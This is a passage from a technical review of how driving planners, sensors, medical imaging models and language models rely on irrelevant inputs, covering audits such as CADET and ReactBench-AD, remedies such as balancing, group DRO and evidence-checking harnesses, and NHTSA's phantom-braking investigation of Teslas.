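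Open-loop tests need few resources and use real images, so it matters how well they predict actual driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship among models of the same design, but the relationship did not hold across designs. One reason, as Guan and colleagues point out, is that open-loop tests can penalise a good alternative. For example, a planner that passes a parked van loses points if the human driver waited behind it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop tests can't measure whether a model recovers from its own errors.

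Closed-loop tests don't rule out shortcuts either. The default one for end-to-end driving is Bench2Drive, which *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes as 220 simulated routes, each built around one difficult situation. Many models receive a target point on the road ahead that shows where the route leads. According to earlier work cited in *Comfortably Stuck*, these models learn to steer towards the point as a shortcut, which may explain some of the gains that developers credit to a better design.

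### The CADET audit

CADET, the 2026 audit by Guo and colleagues, looks for irrelevant inputs inside a finished planner. Unlike CausalVAD, which retrains the planner, it leaves the model unchanged. It divides the change in the plan when an object is deleted by the largest such change in that frame, which gives each object an influence I between 0 and 1. A separate relevance score estimates whether the object could physically affect the car:

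ρ = c × max(π, τ) × w.

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, and π is the overlap between the object's expected path and the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency τ rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and w is a weight that is higher for road users such as pedestrians. The two scores combine into a measure of unjustified reliance:

PCR = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ).

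The last factor raises the score if an object's influence varies between environments such as sun and rain, but it has no effect when the audit uses single frames. CADET flags an object if its PCR exceeds 0.5 and its relevance is below 0.6. In Guo and colleagues' simulated scenes, the average mailbox had an influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, which gives a PCR of 0.79. The average vehicle in the car's path had a similar influence, 0.76, but its relevance of 0.78 kept it from being flagged.

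The audit also changes scenes in three ways. A *spurious* perturbation deletes or inserts an irrelevant object, and the plan should stay the same. A *causal-link* perturbation changes something relevant, such as by making the car in front brake, and the plan should change in the right direction. A *distribution-shift* perturbation changes the style of the scene, such as from day to night, and the plan should stay the same.

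Guo and colleagues found that the spurious test can give a planner a perfect score whether or not its repair was any good. This happens when the repair deletes every object with a low relevance score and the test then deletes the same objects to see whether the plan changes. The second deletion has no effect because the objects are already gone. They avoided this by inserting a new object that no repair had yet dealt with.

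The test of CADET used 400 simulated scenes and a mock planner that wrongly braked for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunshine. Of the objects CADET flagged, 95% were real shortcuts, and it found 89% of all the shortcuts. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of the shortcuts, but only 34% of its flags were correct, because a car ahead also has a large influence. These conditions favour CADET because the shortcuts were objects beside the road, which a score based on geometry identifies easily.

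The researchers then audited SparseDrive, a public planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes containing 4,016 detected objects. Deleting a relevant object changed the plan by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%, a ratio of 9.46 before rounding. But the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8% on average, so in some frames an object that could not physically affect the car changed the plan as much as a typical relevant one.

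### The average object and the worst frame

The ratio of about 9.5 suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to relevant objects. But this ratio describes a typical object, and a frame contains about 40 irrelevant ones. A car brakes needlessly if any one of them moves the plan far enough.

The average influence of irrelevant objects can be low even if a few of them change the plan drastically. Suppose one irrelevant object in 10,000 cut the planned distance in half. This would raise the average from 0.5% to 0.505%, which nobody would notice, but at 40 objects per frame and ten frames per second, it would happen about every 25 seconds. The average is useful for comparing how much two planners rely on relevant objects. To decide whether a car is safe, an engineer needs to know how bad the worst frames are and how often they occur, and 81 frames are far too few to estimate that.

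SparseDrive's worst frames are also less alarming than they first appear. The 4.8% is the largest of about 40 values per frame, whereas the 4.6% for relevant objects is an average. A 5% change is roughly one metre on a 20-metre plan, which is a slight slowing rather than an emergency stop. Since CADET divides by the largest influence in each frame, a frame with no relevant objects will always have an irrelevant one with an influence of 1, however little it moves the plan. The number of flagged objects (1.63 per frame) is therefore a poor measure of danger.

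It matters more whether an irrelevant object's influence lasts. A planner makes a new plan several times a second, so an error in one frame may fade before the car slows noticeably. If the same object distorts every plan for two seconds, passengers will feel it. Guo and colleagues reset the planner's memory before each frame and never let it drive, so they can't tell brief errors from lasting ones. When they deleted the flagged objects, the average distance from the human path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They take this small change as evidence that open-loop error doesn't reflect reliance on irrelevant objects, but it also means they haven't shown that the car would drive better without those objects.

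There is also no independent record of which objects in the real frames were irrelevant. An ice cream van parked well off the road gets a low relevance score, although a careful driver slows down near one because children may run out. CADET can delete only what the planner has listed as an object, so the audit would miss a façade or shadow that affects the plan directly from the pixels.

### Hazards that barely change the plan

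SparseDrive changed its plan by less than 5% on average when a relevant object disappeared, so planners also need a test with relevant objects. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) provides one by inserting a pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving images. It places each object where the car's front bumper would be in half a second to two seconds and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan must come from the object.

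One experiment tested six recent driving models built on large language-and-image models or video generators, and most barely reacted to pedestrians. When a pedestrian was crossing, 34.9% of the plans from a model called AutoVLA moved by less than five centimetres on average. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead. Showing it the pedestrian raised its share of safe plans by 36 percentage points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

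The Alpamayo models usually failed to slow enough for inserted pedestrians, even when their reasoning mentioned them. The models write out this reasoning before planning, and in most of these scenes it called for slowing or stopping. The error with stationary cars was different. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary only 33% of the time and mostly planned to keep its distance, as if following a moving vehicle. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that this may be a bias from training, where the car ahead is usually moving. If so, the model is relying on a shortcut that makes it brake too little.

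Training for ordinary driving can make the problem worse. Another model, ReCogDrive, has three public versions from successive stages of training. Its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, the safety gain from seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 percentage points to 4.9 and then 3.3.

A standard object detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, which counters the objection that they look artificial. The researchers also ran a test without inserted objects, using 308 real images with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead. They changed only the car's speed input, so that the car was about to hit the vehicle. The middle version of ReCogDrive planned a safe path in 6.8% of these cases. A stronger objection is that the test is open-loop. A car that failed to brake in one plan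 might brake in the next, although half a second to impact leaves little time for that.

### Shadows, reflections and glass

Other experiments start with errors in perception. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied lane markings in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*. They built 94 scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and added 14 kinds of disturbance at five levels of severity. Sunlight through a railing, for example, can cast bright stripes on the road that look like lane lines.

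Shadows lowered the accuracy of seven lane detectors by 7.2 percentage points on average, and reflections from the sun, street lights and other vehicles lowered it by about 7. Across all disturbances, accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19 at the most severe. These overall averages combine errors caused by spurious inputs with errors caused by missing information, because some of the disturbances are vehicles and pedestrians that cover the real lane markings.

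The effect on driving was larger. Zhang and colleagues tested LMDrive, a driving model based on a language model, in eight simulated scenes and counted a failure if the car drifted more than 28.5 centimetres sideways within 2.5 seconds. It failed 77.5% of the time with the disturbances and 11.25% without. They also tested OpenPilot, a driver assistance system used in real cars, in a simulator, where tyre marks led it to steer into a wall.

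In tests on a tabletop track, lamps cast shadows and textured patches imitated road damage. A small robot that followed lane markings completed 32 of 40 runs without these disturbances and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, which used a language model, completed 23 runs without them and 4 with them. A detector that is right about most of the lane can still send a vehicle off it in one bad stretch, so a loss of a few points in accuracy can cause many failed runs. But the first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and chose only between left, right and straight, so its failure rate doesn't apply to cars.

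Lidar can also detect false objects, called ghosts. A laser pulse can bounce off a window, hit a person and return by the same route. Because the sensor calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, it places a second person behind the glass. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) recorded such reflections with a mobile lidar in ten places with a lot of glass. In a separate test of 102 frames, a standard detector classified 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians. Filtering the data with a network that examines how the returning light varies over time reduced this to 1.34%.

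That is a large improvement, but the figure counts only ghosts, so it doesn't show whether the filter also removed real pedestrians. Ikeda and colleagues note a similar trade-off in the hardware, where more sensitive lidar detects objects farther away but also picks up more of the weak reflections that create ghosts. They recorded in clear weather and didn't test whether a ghost behind a shop window would make a car brake.

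Radar ghosts form in a similar way. *RISE* (2025), which studies indoor radar, describes signals that travel from the sensor to a wall, then to a person and back. Depending on the direction of the detour, the ghost appears slightly behind the real person or off to one side. *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar* (2026) tests methods for identifying ghosts in a scene with three real targets, each with two ghosts. Such a scene can test whether a method separates ghosts from real objects, but it can't measure how often ghosts occur or cause false braking on public roads.

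Pictures of objects can also mislead a driving system, even though the camera records them correctly. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could pick out abnormal driving scenes, including one with a stop sign on a billboard. GPT-4o classified the billboard as normal because it "does not directly impact vehicle operation", and the researchers counted this as a failure. The answer is right about what a driver should do, but it doesn't account for the risk that a sign detector will mistake the pictured sign for a real one.

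People can also create false sensor readings on purpose, as *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) demonstrated with lidar on a test car.

### When inputs disagree

By changing VAD's speed input, Li and colleagues in effect tested how it handles conflicting inputs. When the speed was set to zero while the cameras showed the car moving through traffic, VAD planned to stay still. When the speed was set to 100 metres per second, which was absurd given the images, VAD's planned path missed the human driver's path by an average of 208 metres. VAD had no effective way of checking one input against the other.

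Theodoridis and colleagues gave the Alpamayo models mismatched images and reasoning. They paired the original image, which had no hazard, with the written reasoning from the edited scene, and then paired the edited image with the original reasoning. Showing the models the hazard improved safety more than giving them an instruction to yield to it. When the hazard was visible, the matching text made the plan somewhat safer than the text from the original scene did. The models therefore used both inputs but gave more weight to the image. Even with an explicit instruction to stop immediately, they still collided in most cases.

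Neither experiment tests the case that matters most for false braking, in which one sensor reports an obstacle and another shows a clear road. The lane and lidar studies also test each sensor's errors separately. The earlier calculation for a second sensor assumed that the sensors fail independently. Glass could undermine that assumption, because a window can reflect both a person's image into a camera and a laser pulse into a lidar.

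### What simulators and recordings leave out

Some false detections rarely occur in simulation. According to Ikeda and colleagues, CARLA doesn't model light that bounces several times, so its lidar won't produce ghost objects behind glass. A planner could therefore drive safely in simulation without ever encountering one. Simulators can also add errors. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* found that its object detector often reported traffic signs and street lights that weren't there in CARLA images, and suggested that using real images might reduce the problem.

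In the lane experiments, detectors trained on three collections of real images scored 77% to 97% on their own test images but only 48% to 58% on the simulated ones (measured by F1, which combines missed and false lane lines). Some of that drop comes from shadows and other disturbances, and some from the simulator, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between their simulated images and real roads as comparatively small. Only the comparison between disturbed and undisturbed simulated scenes isolates the effect of the disturbances.

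Recordings have real light and glass, but the traffic in them can't react to the tested car. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines simulated images with recorded paths for the other vehicles, which follow those paths whatever the tested car does. If the car brakes for a shadow, the recorded driver behind it won't brake or swerve, so the test can't show how likely a real driver is to avoid a collision. Simulated drivers can react, but *DriveE2E* warns that their behaviour may be unstable or unrealistic.

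## Trials of methods meant to remove the dependence

A developer who finds that a model depends on an irrelevant or spurious input can change the training data, change the training objective, or add checks to run at each decision. Researchers have proposed many remedies of each kind, but Müller and Berens point out that most studies try one method or a few settings. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues reviewed 173 papers on medical imaging and sorted the remedies into those that manipulate data, those that separate or suppress features, and those that use medical knowledge. They called for standard benchmarks.

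### Changing the training data

Müller and Berens compared several remedies on the same images in a 2026 benchmark. In one test, they trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, using images chosen so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. After ordinary training, the network had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on test images where the correlation was reversed.

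Balancing is the simplest remedy. During training, the developer draws the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often, here about 19 times as often, until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. This raised the AUROC to 0.84 on the reversed images and from 0.79 to 0.88 on the archive's ordinary test images. Part of the second gain arose because the researchers had made the training data far more skewed than the archive. In a parallel test on handwritten digits, no remedy helped much until the correlation in training exceeded 85%.

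Balancing requires a label for the spurious input on every training image. Like the backdoor adjustment, it also needs examples of every combination.

Augmentation creates the missing examples by altering existing ones. A developer might randomly swap the lettering on X-rays so that it no longer predicts anything, or vary contrast and cropping without targeting a particular shortcut. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that image augmentation made it harder for AI to detect race and other demographic traits in medical images and improved fairness between groups. However, an alteration can also hide something relevant, as when a change in contrast erases a faint lesion.

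Deleting the input is more drastic and often fails because other inputs carry the same information, as with the hospital marker on an X-ray. In driving, a developer can instead withhold an input some of the time. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes how ChauffeurNet, an early driving model, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training. The model then can't rely on past motion alone but can still use it when it helps.

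### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error), so a group that makes up 5% of the examples has little influence. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

minimise over f: max_g R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. The groups are usually combinations of a diagnosis and a spurious input, such as patients who have a collapsed lung but no chest drain.

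Suppose model A relies on the drain. It has a loss of 0.05 on the 95% of films where the drain matches the diagnosis and 0.60 on the rest, which averages 0.08. Model B relies on the lung and has losses of 0.12 and 0.15, which average 0.12. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours A. Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group, so it favours B, even though B does worse on most films. Group DRO also needs group labels, and it can fail when a large network memorises the training films, because the loss is then close to zero in every group.

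Adversarial training is meant to remove spurious information from the network's internal features. A second classifier learns to predict the spurious input, such as the patient's sex, from those features, while the network learns features that make the second classifier fail.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined whether medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts. Their models for chest X-rays from a Boston hospital were less accurate for some patient groups than others. The models that best predicted race, sex and age also had the largest accuracy gaps between groups, which suggests but doesn't prove that they used shortcuts. Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, reports that the researchers tried adversarial training and training for the worst-performing group.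 On new X-rays from the same hospital, both methods worked fairly well and reduced overall accuracy only slightly.

*Feature disentanglement* keeps the information but confines it. The network splits its internal features into one part for the disease, z₁, and another for the spurious input, z₂. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ × D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures the statistical dependence between the two parts and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Müller and Berens tried several versions of D, including distance correlation and mutual information, both of which are zero only if the parts are independent. Besides the chest X-rays, they used eye scans in which an artificial noise pattern went with drusen, small deposits under the retina. The table gives results for the reversed correlation, and its last column shows how well the patient's sex could be predicted from the features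 meant for the disease (50% is chance).

| Method | AUROC, fluid around the lungs | AUROC, drusen | Sex predicted from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

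On the X-rays, distance correlation alone did almost nothing, and adding it to balancing gained 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Balancing is enough if only accuracy matters. The last column gives a reason to go further, because it shows that a balanced network still carries a good deal of information about sex, which a later adjustment to the model could pick up. On the eye scans, the combination was clearly better than balancing alone. Mutual information did well without balancing, but it needs a second network to estimate the dependence, and that network requires much more training.

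### Causal training for driving

These methods don't carry over directly to driving because nobody has labelled every spurious input in a driving archive. Tang and colleagues adapted the backdoor adjustment for the planner CausalVAD, which uses 19 typical contexts instead of such labels (10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for other road users). One module corrects the scores that classify objects. Another estimates how much of the planner's information about, say, nearby cars can be predicted from the map context, and subtracts part of that predictable information. At an intersection, this should leave the planner with information about how the other cars' behaviour differs from what cars usually do there.

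In open-loop tests on nuScenes, CausalVAD's plans were on average 0.54 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.74 for the planner it was built on. The share of plans that resulted in a collision fell from 0.44% to 0.11%, and CausalVAD ran only slightly slower (5.4 frames a second instead of 5.6). The gain was smaller in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, where the success rate rose from 14.2% to 19.4% and the car still failed on about four routes out of five.

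Tang and colleagues also falsified the speed reading to test how much each planner relied on it. With the speed set to zero, the error rose to 6.94 metres for the original planner and 4.80 for CausalVAD, about nine times the normal error in both cases. Halving the speed made both about five times worse. Tang and colleagues present CausalVAD's lower error at zero speed as evidence of weaker reliance, but its normal error was also lower. The relative increases differed clearly only at an unrealistic reading of 100 metres per second, where the error rose 25-fold for the original and 11-fold for CausalVAD. CausalVAD performed better on these tests but still relies heavily on the speed reading, though some reliance on speed is appropriate.

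Huang and colleagues attribute causal confusion to training models to copy human paths, which include drifting, personal style and small errors that nothing in the scene explains. Their method, perception-guided self-supervision, adds three training signals taken from the model's own perception. It trains the planner to choose among the left, current and right lanes, moves points on the human path to the centre of the chosen lane if they are near enough, and penalises planned paths that overlap the predicted position of another road user.

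The method reached a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive and completed 48.64% of the routes without a collision or infraction. VAD, which has a similar design, scored 42.35 and completed 15.00% this way. A fairer comparison is with the same network trained only to imitate, which succeeded on 14.9% of merging and overtaking routes, against 54.2% with the three signals added. A version trained without imitation succeeded on 33.4%, even though its open-loop error was more than three times as large, so the car's good driving evidently did not come from copying the human path closely.

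However, the benchmark's comfort score fell from 46.01 for VAD to 12.37. The researchers also did not run a perturbation test, so the improvement could come from better lane guidance and collision avoidance rather than from less attention to irrelevant inputs.

### Filtering what a language model reads

Developers can try to correct a language model without retraining it by changing its instructions or the input text. However, Vishwanath and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect on results in MedDistractQA, their test with stray sentences. Extra training on medical text didn't reliably help either. Of two medical versions of the same Llama model, only one resisted distractors better than the original.

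They also tried retrieval, in which software finds passages in a reference work and adds them to the question. Adding excerpts from a standard medical textbook had effects ranging from a 10.3% loss in accuracy to a 1.9% gain. This shows that retrieved text can itself distract a model. The researchers added the excerpts only to the original questions, not to those with stray sentences, so they didn't test whether retrieval could help a model distracted by something else.

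EXCISE, by Hong and colleagues, filters the case instead. It blocks the sentence with the most influence on the answer, but only if the model's hidden states indicate that it is inconsistent with the rest of the case. This avoids relying on the model's stated judgement of relevance, which the model may not follow. However, the filter could block a true finding that fits badly with the rest of the case.

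EVD-Harness checks the model's reasoning without changing the text. Feng, Lu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, 2026) tested it on published cases presented one finding at a time, with ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model either waits or commits to a diagnosis. The harness first retrieves notes on findings that distinguish similar diseases. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a separate call to the same model reviews it and must quote supporting passages from the patient's record. Software checks that the quotations are exact, and the harness replaces any diagnosis that lacks an approved review or valid quotations with a decision to wait.

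The researchers then added text with no new diagnostic information and counted the cases whose outcome changed.

| Model | Irrelevant text, model alone | Irrelevant text, with harness | Repeated findings, model alone | Repeated findings, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.5% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.0% | 1.1% | 31.7% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 3.4% |
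| Kimi-K2.6 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 21.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 30.8% | 3.4% |

Paraphrased findings gave similar figures. The harness produced the largest reduction in flips among these trials, but irrelevant text did no more harm than repeating a finding the model had already seen. Much of the instability it reduced was therefore general. A change between a diagnosis and no diagnosis also counted as a flip, and Claude Opus 4.8 on its own never committed to a diagnosis in 59.8% of the original cases. Showing that model fewer of its own past decisions and changing the response format raised its accuracy from 37.5% to 75.0% on a sample of 200 cases, without any retrieval or review.

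Retrieval helped here, unlike in MedDistractQA. Removing the notes lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 percentage points, and substituting randomly chosen notes recovered only about one point. The notes seem to help because they concern differences between the diagnoses under consideration.

### Choosing which evidence to request

A system can also avoid a distractor by never asking for it. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveMedAgent*, trained a small controller called PolicyNet to decide when a model should request another piece of evidence, such as an image or a test result, and when it should stop. Each request in the training cases receives a score:

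u = 1/(rank after) − 1/(rank before) − λ × cost,

where rank is the position of the right diagnosis in the model's list. A scan that moves the right diagnosis from fourth place to first improves the first part by 0.75. With λ at 0.5 and the highest possible cost of 1, its score is 0.25. Evidence that pushes the right diagnosis down the list scores below zero, so the controller learns to avoid requests of that kind.

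GPT-4o with PolicyNet was right on 62.1% of picture cases from a medical journal, and on 61.7% when the researchers added two irrelevant items to the available evidence. When GPT-4o received all the evidence at once, the added items lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 49.3%. PolicyNet's tests also cost 30% less. A plain prompt that asked the model after each item whether more evidence was worth its cost was almost as stable but less accurate (58.4% without the added items and 57.7% with them).

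PolicyNet protects a model from irrelevant evidence only when that evidence arrives as a separate item. If a useful report contains an irrelevant sentence, requesting the report also gives the model that sentence.

### Separating the conversation from the diagnosis

Patients who are already sure of a diagnosis can give a model misleading input. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o mini play patients who favoured a wrong diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it, while the contrary facts stayed in the conversation. Accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points in six models, all from 2024 or earlier.

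Making the models' output less random didn't help. Asking them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions didn't help either, and it lowered accuracy in four of the six models. A prompt to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

The researchers then let each model talk to the patient but gave the transcript to o1-mini, a model built to reason at length, for the final diagnosis. With biased patients, this dual-system design raised accuracy by 9.7 to 38.7 points for five models and lowered it by 1.0 point for GPT-4o. Part of the gain is unrelated to bias, because o1-mini also did better than the original models with unbiased patients. The drop in accuracy between unbiased and biased patients is a better measure of robustness. Under the dual-system design, that drop shrank from 39.0 points to 14.8 for GPT-3.5 but grew from 8.5 to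 12.4 for GPT-4o. When o1-mini conducted the whole consultation, the drop was only 2.1 points. The transcript seems to carry the patient's bias, so using o1-mini for the diagnosis can't fully correct for bias that affected the model conducting the interview.

### A second sensor, or no answer

A car can combine reports from several sensors, but the benefit depends on the rule it uses. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of real obstacles and each report a false one in 1 of every 1,000 clear scenes, independently of each other. A car that brakes only if both report an obstacle will brake falsely in one clear scene in a million, but it will miss about 2% of real obstacles. A car that brakes if either reports one will miss 1 real obstacle in 10,000 and brake falsely in about 1 clear scene in 500. Weighing each report by its reliability can do better than either rule, provided the engineers know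 how often the sensors fail together. If a tenth of the first sensor's false reports come from something that also triggers the second, such as glass, the rule that requires both gives about one false stop in 10,000 clear scenes, a hundred times as many as when the sensors err independently.

Manufacturers such as Waymo and Tesla disagree about whether sensors other than cameras are worth having. The trials of CausalVAD and perception-guided self-supervision can't settle this, since both planners use only cameras.

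A model that abstains gives no answer and passes the case to a person, usually because its confidence is low or the input looks unlike its training data. This works better for an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner than for a shortcut, because a film with the usual hospital marker looks familiar and a model that relies on the marker will be confident. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In seven language models that Feng and colleagues tested, the average gap between the two was between 31 and 78 percentage points.

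Abstention can also lower the harness's accuracy. On a set of exam questions where all the information was available from the start, the reviewing step lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 7.8 points, because waiting could bring no new evidence and an unanswered question counted as an error. In a clinic, a refusal may well be better than a wrong diagnosis, but the score doesn't reflect that. A moving car has no equivalent option. It can slow down, stop or hand control to the driver, but slowing down for an unfamiliar object that is only a harmless shadow is the error the engineers wanted to prevent.

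### Shortcuts nobody named in advance

Balancing, group DRO, adversarial training and disentanglement, as these trials used them, all require someone to identify and label the spurious input. Müller and Berens had labels for sex and for the noise pattern, so their results provide little evidence about shortcuts missing from the records. There is some reason for pessimism about those, because when Hill and colleagues blocked one signal in their knee X-rays, the network learned another.

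CausalVAD finds its contexts by clustering, so nobody has to name them. But the researchers tested it against reliance on the speed reading and the excess of straight driving in nuScenes, two biases that were already well known. The method would not correct for a context the clusters miss.

The text methods are probably more general, because they check whether a statement supports a diagnosis rather than whether it belongs to a list of known distractors. EVD-Harness handled irrelevant, repeated and paraphrased text about equally well without training on any of them. PolicyNet depends more on its training. Its accuracy with two distractors fell from 62.5% to 57.5% when its training didn't take distractors into account, so it may do worse with kinds of irrelevant evidence that it wasn't trained on.

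### Another hospital, another road

The Boston models provide the most direct test of whether a remedy still works at other hospitals. When the researchers applied the corrected models to X-rays from five other hospital datasets, overall accuracy stayed high, but large gaps between groups of patients reappeared in some of the models. According to Trafton, adversarial training held up slightly better than training aimed at improving results for the worst-performing group. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to evaluate outside models on their own patients, and to train models on their own data if they have enough.

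This result is expected in theory, because balancing or reweighting removes a correlation as it exists in the training data, and another hospital may have a different one. A gap can also reappear for other reasons, such as poorer X-rays for one group at the new hospital, so the result doesn't prove that the old shortcut came back. Either way, a hospital that buys a corrected model can't assume that the correction will hold for its own patients. Müller and Berens reversed a correlation within each archive, which severely tests one shortcut but doesn't test new scanners or new patients.

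The evidence from driving is mildly encouraging. CausalVAD scored 87.2 on NAVSIM, a second benchmark, against 80.5 for the model it was built on. Huang and colleagues trained and tested in the same simulator, which provides the correct lane centres for training. They warn that weak perception on other roads could impair planning. A method that learns from perceived objects also has no obvious protection when the system detects an object that isn't there.

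Among the language systems, EVD-Harness improved all five models on one exam set that differed from its main test and four of the five on another. Ma and colleagues trained a separate PolicyNet for each model and do not claim that a PolicyNet trained for one model would work with another.

### Relevant inputs that a remedy suppresses

Most of these remedies raised accuracy, which suggests that they did not lose much relevant information, but there were exceptions. On the X-rays, one disentanglement method, based on a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, lowered the AUROC on ordinary test images from 0.79 to 0.74. In driving, Huang and colleagues tried the collision penalty without the two lane signals. The success rate rose from 16.5% to 25.0% in merging but fell from 13.3% to 6.7% in overtaking, probably because the car became too cautious around stationary obstacles.

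Ma and colleagues warn that a controller like PolicyNet could learn to request too few costly tests for rare or ambiguous cases, which would look efficient but delay diagnosis. If such cases are rare, average accuracy would barely fall. Raising the cost penalty from 0.5 to 5 cut spending by 55% and accuracy by only 1.4 points, but the added errors could fall on the patients who most needed the expensive tests.

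A direct check would be to change a relevant input and see whether the repaired system responds. EVD-Harness comes closest to passing one. Feng and colleagues had marked the point in each case at which the evidence first singled out the right diagnosis. The models committed to a diagnosis at exactly that point in 25% to 42% of cases on their own and in 66% to 74% with the harness, so the harness made them steadier without stopping them from responding to the decisive finding. The evidence for the two driving methods is thinner. CausalVAD slowed for a car cutting in when the original planner did not, but that was a single scene. Neither method has been put through a test like ReactBench-AD, which inserts pedestrians.

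## Records of vehicles in use: false braking and missed hazards

Simulators and recordings can't show how often a car in ordinary traffic brakes for nothing or misses a hazard. Much of the public evidence comes from the United States, where drivers can complain to the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and manufacturers must report certain crashes with driver assistance or automation engaged. When NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation. It can upgrade this to an engineering analysis, which is required before it can demand a recall. A recall for a software defect is often a software update.

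A *false activation*, which drivers usually call phantom braking, is automatic braking when nothing in the vehicle's path requires it. It can come from adaptive cruise control, which continuously adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, or from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes only when the software predicts an imminent collision.

### Sudden slowing in Teslas

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints concerned adaptive cruise control and Tesla's more advanced assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires driver supervision. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate system in these cars. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). In the typical event it describes, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three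 seconds at highway speed, and the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Most drivers pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped nor left their lanes. NHTSA counted 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, most of them sent to Tesla, and identified no collisions.

Slowing of this kind mainly endangers drivers who follow too closely. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes in the same way, a 20 mph drop shortens the gap by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a car two seconds behind starts with a gap of 63 metres, but a car half a second behind has only 16.

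Many complaints described fast, sunny roads with shadows on them. This is consistent with the simulator experiments in which shadows misled lane detectors, but it is weak evidence that shadows caused the braking. Drivers use cruise control mostly on fast roads, and sunny roads usually have shadows. The complaints would implicate shadows only if shadows were more common in the braking events than in uneventful driving, and NHTSA gives neither figure. Drivers looking for an explanation afterward may also blame a shadow because they saw nothing else on the road.

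NHTSA also found that some of the complaint and field data "aligned with" Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing radar could plausibly increase false braking, because a shadow returns no radar echo, and the lack of an echo can override a camera's false detection. But radar also produces false detections, and the switch required new software, so the timing doesn't show whether the loss of radar or another change was responsible. Comparing cars with and without radar that ran otherwise similar software would be more informative, but NHTSA published no such comparison.

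In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected deceleration. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closing date. This decline is consistent with a successful repair, but the closing document has no yearly figures for 2022 and 2023, when an immediate effect would have appeared. By 2024, Tesla had changed the software many more times and some owners had probably given up reporting.

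NHTSA closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but said that it had not ruled out a safety defect. According to The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025), a German court ruled in February 2025 that the same behaviour, phantom braking, made Autopilot on the Model 3 defective and unsuitable for normal use, and the case then went to a higher court in Munich. The two decisions are compatible because frequent false braking can make a car unfit for its buyer even if it causes no collision that a regulator can identify.

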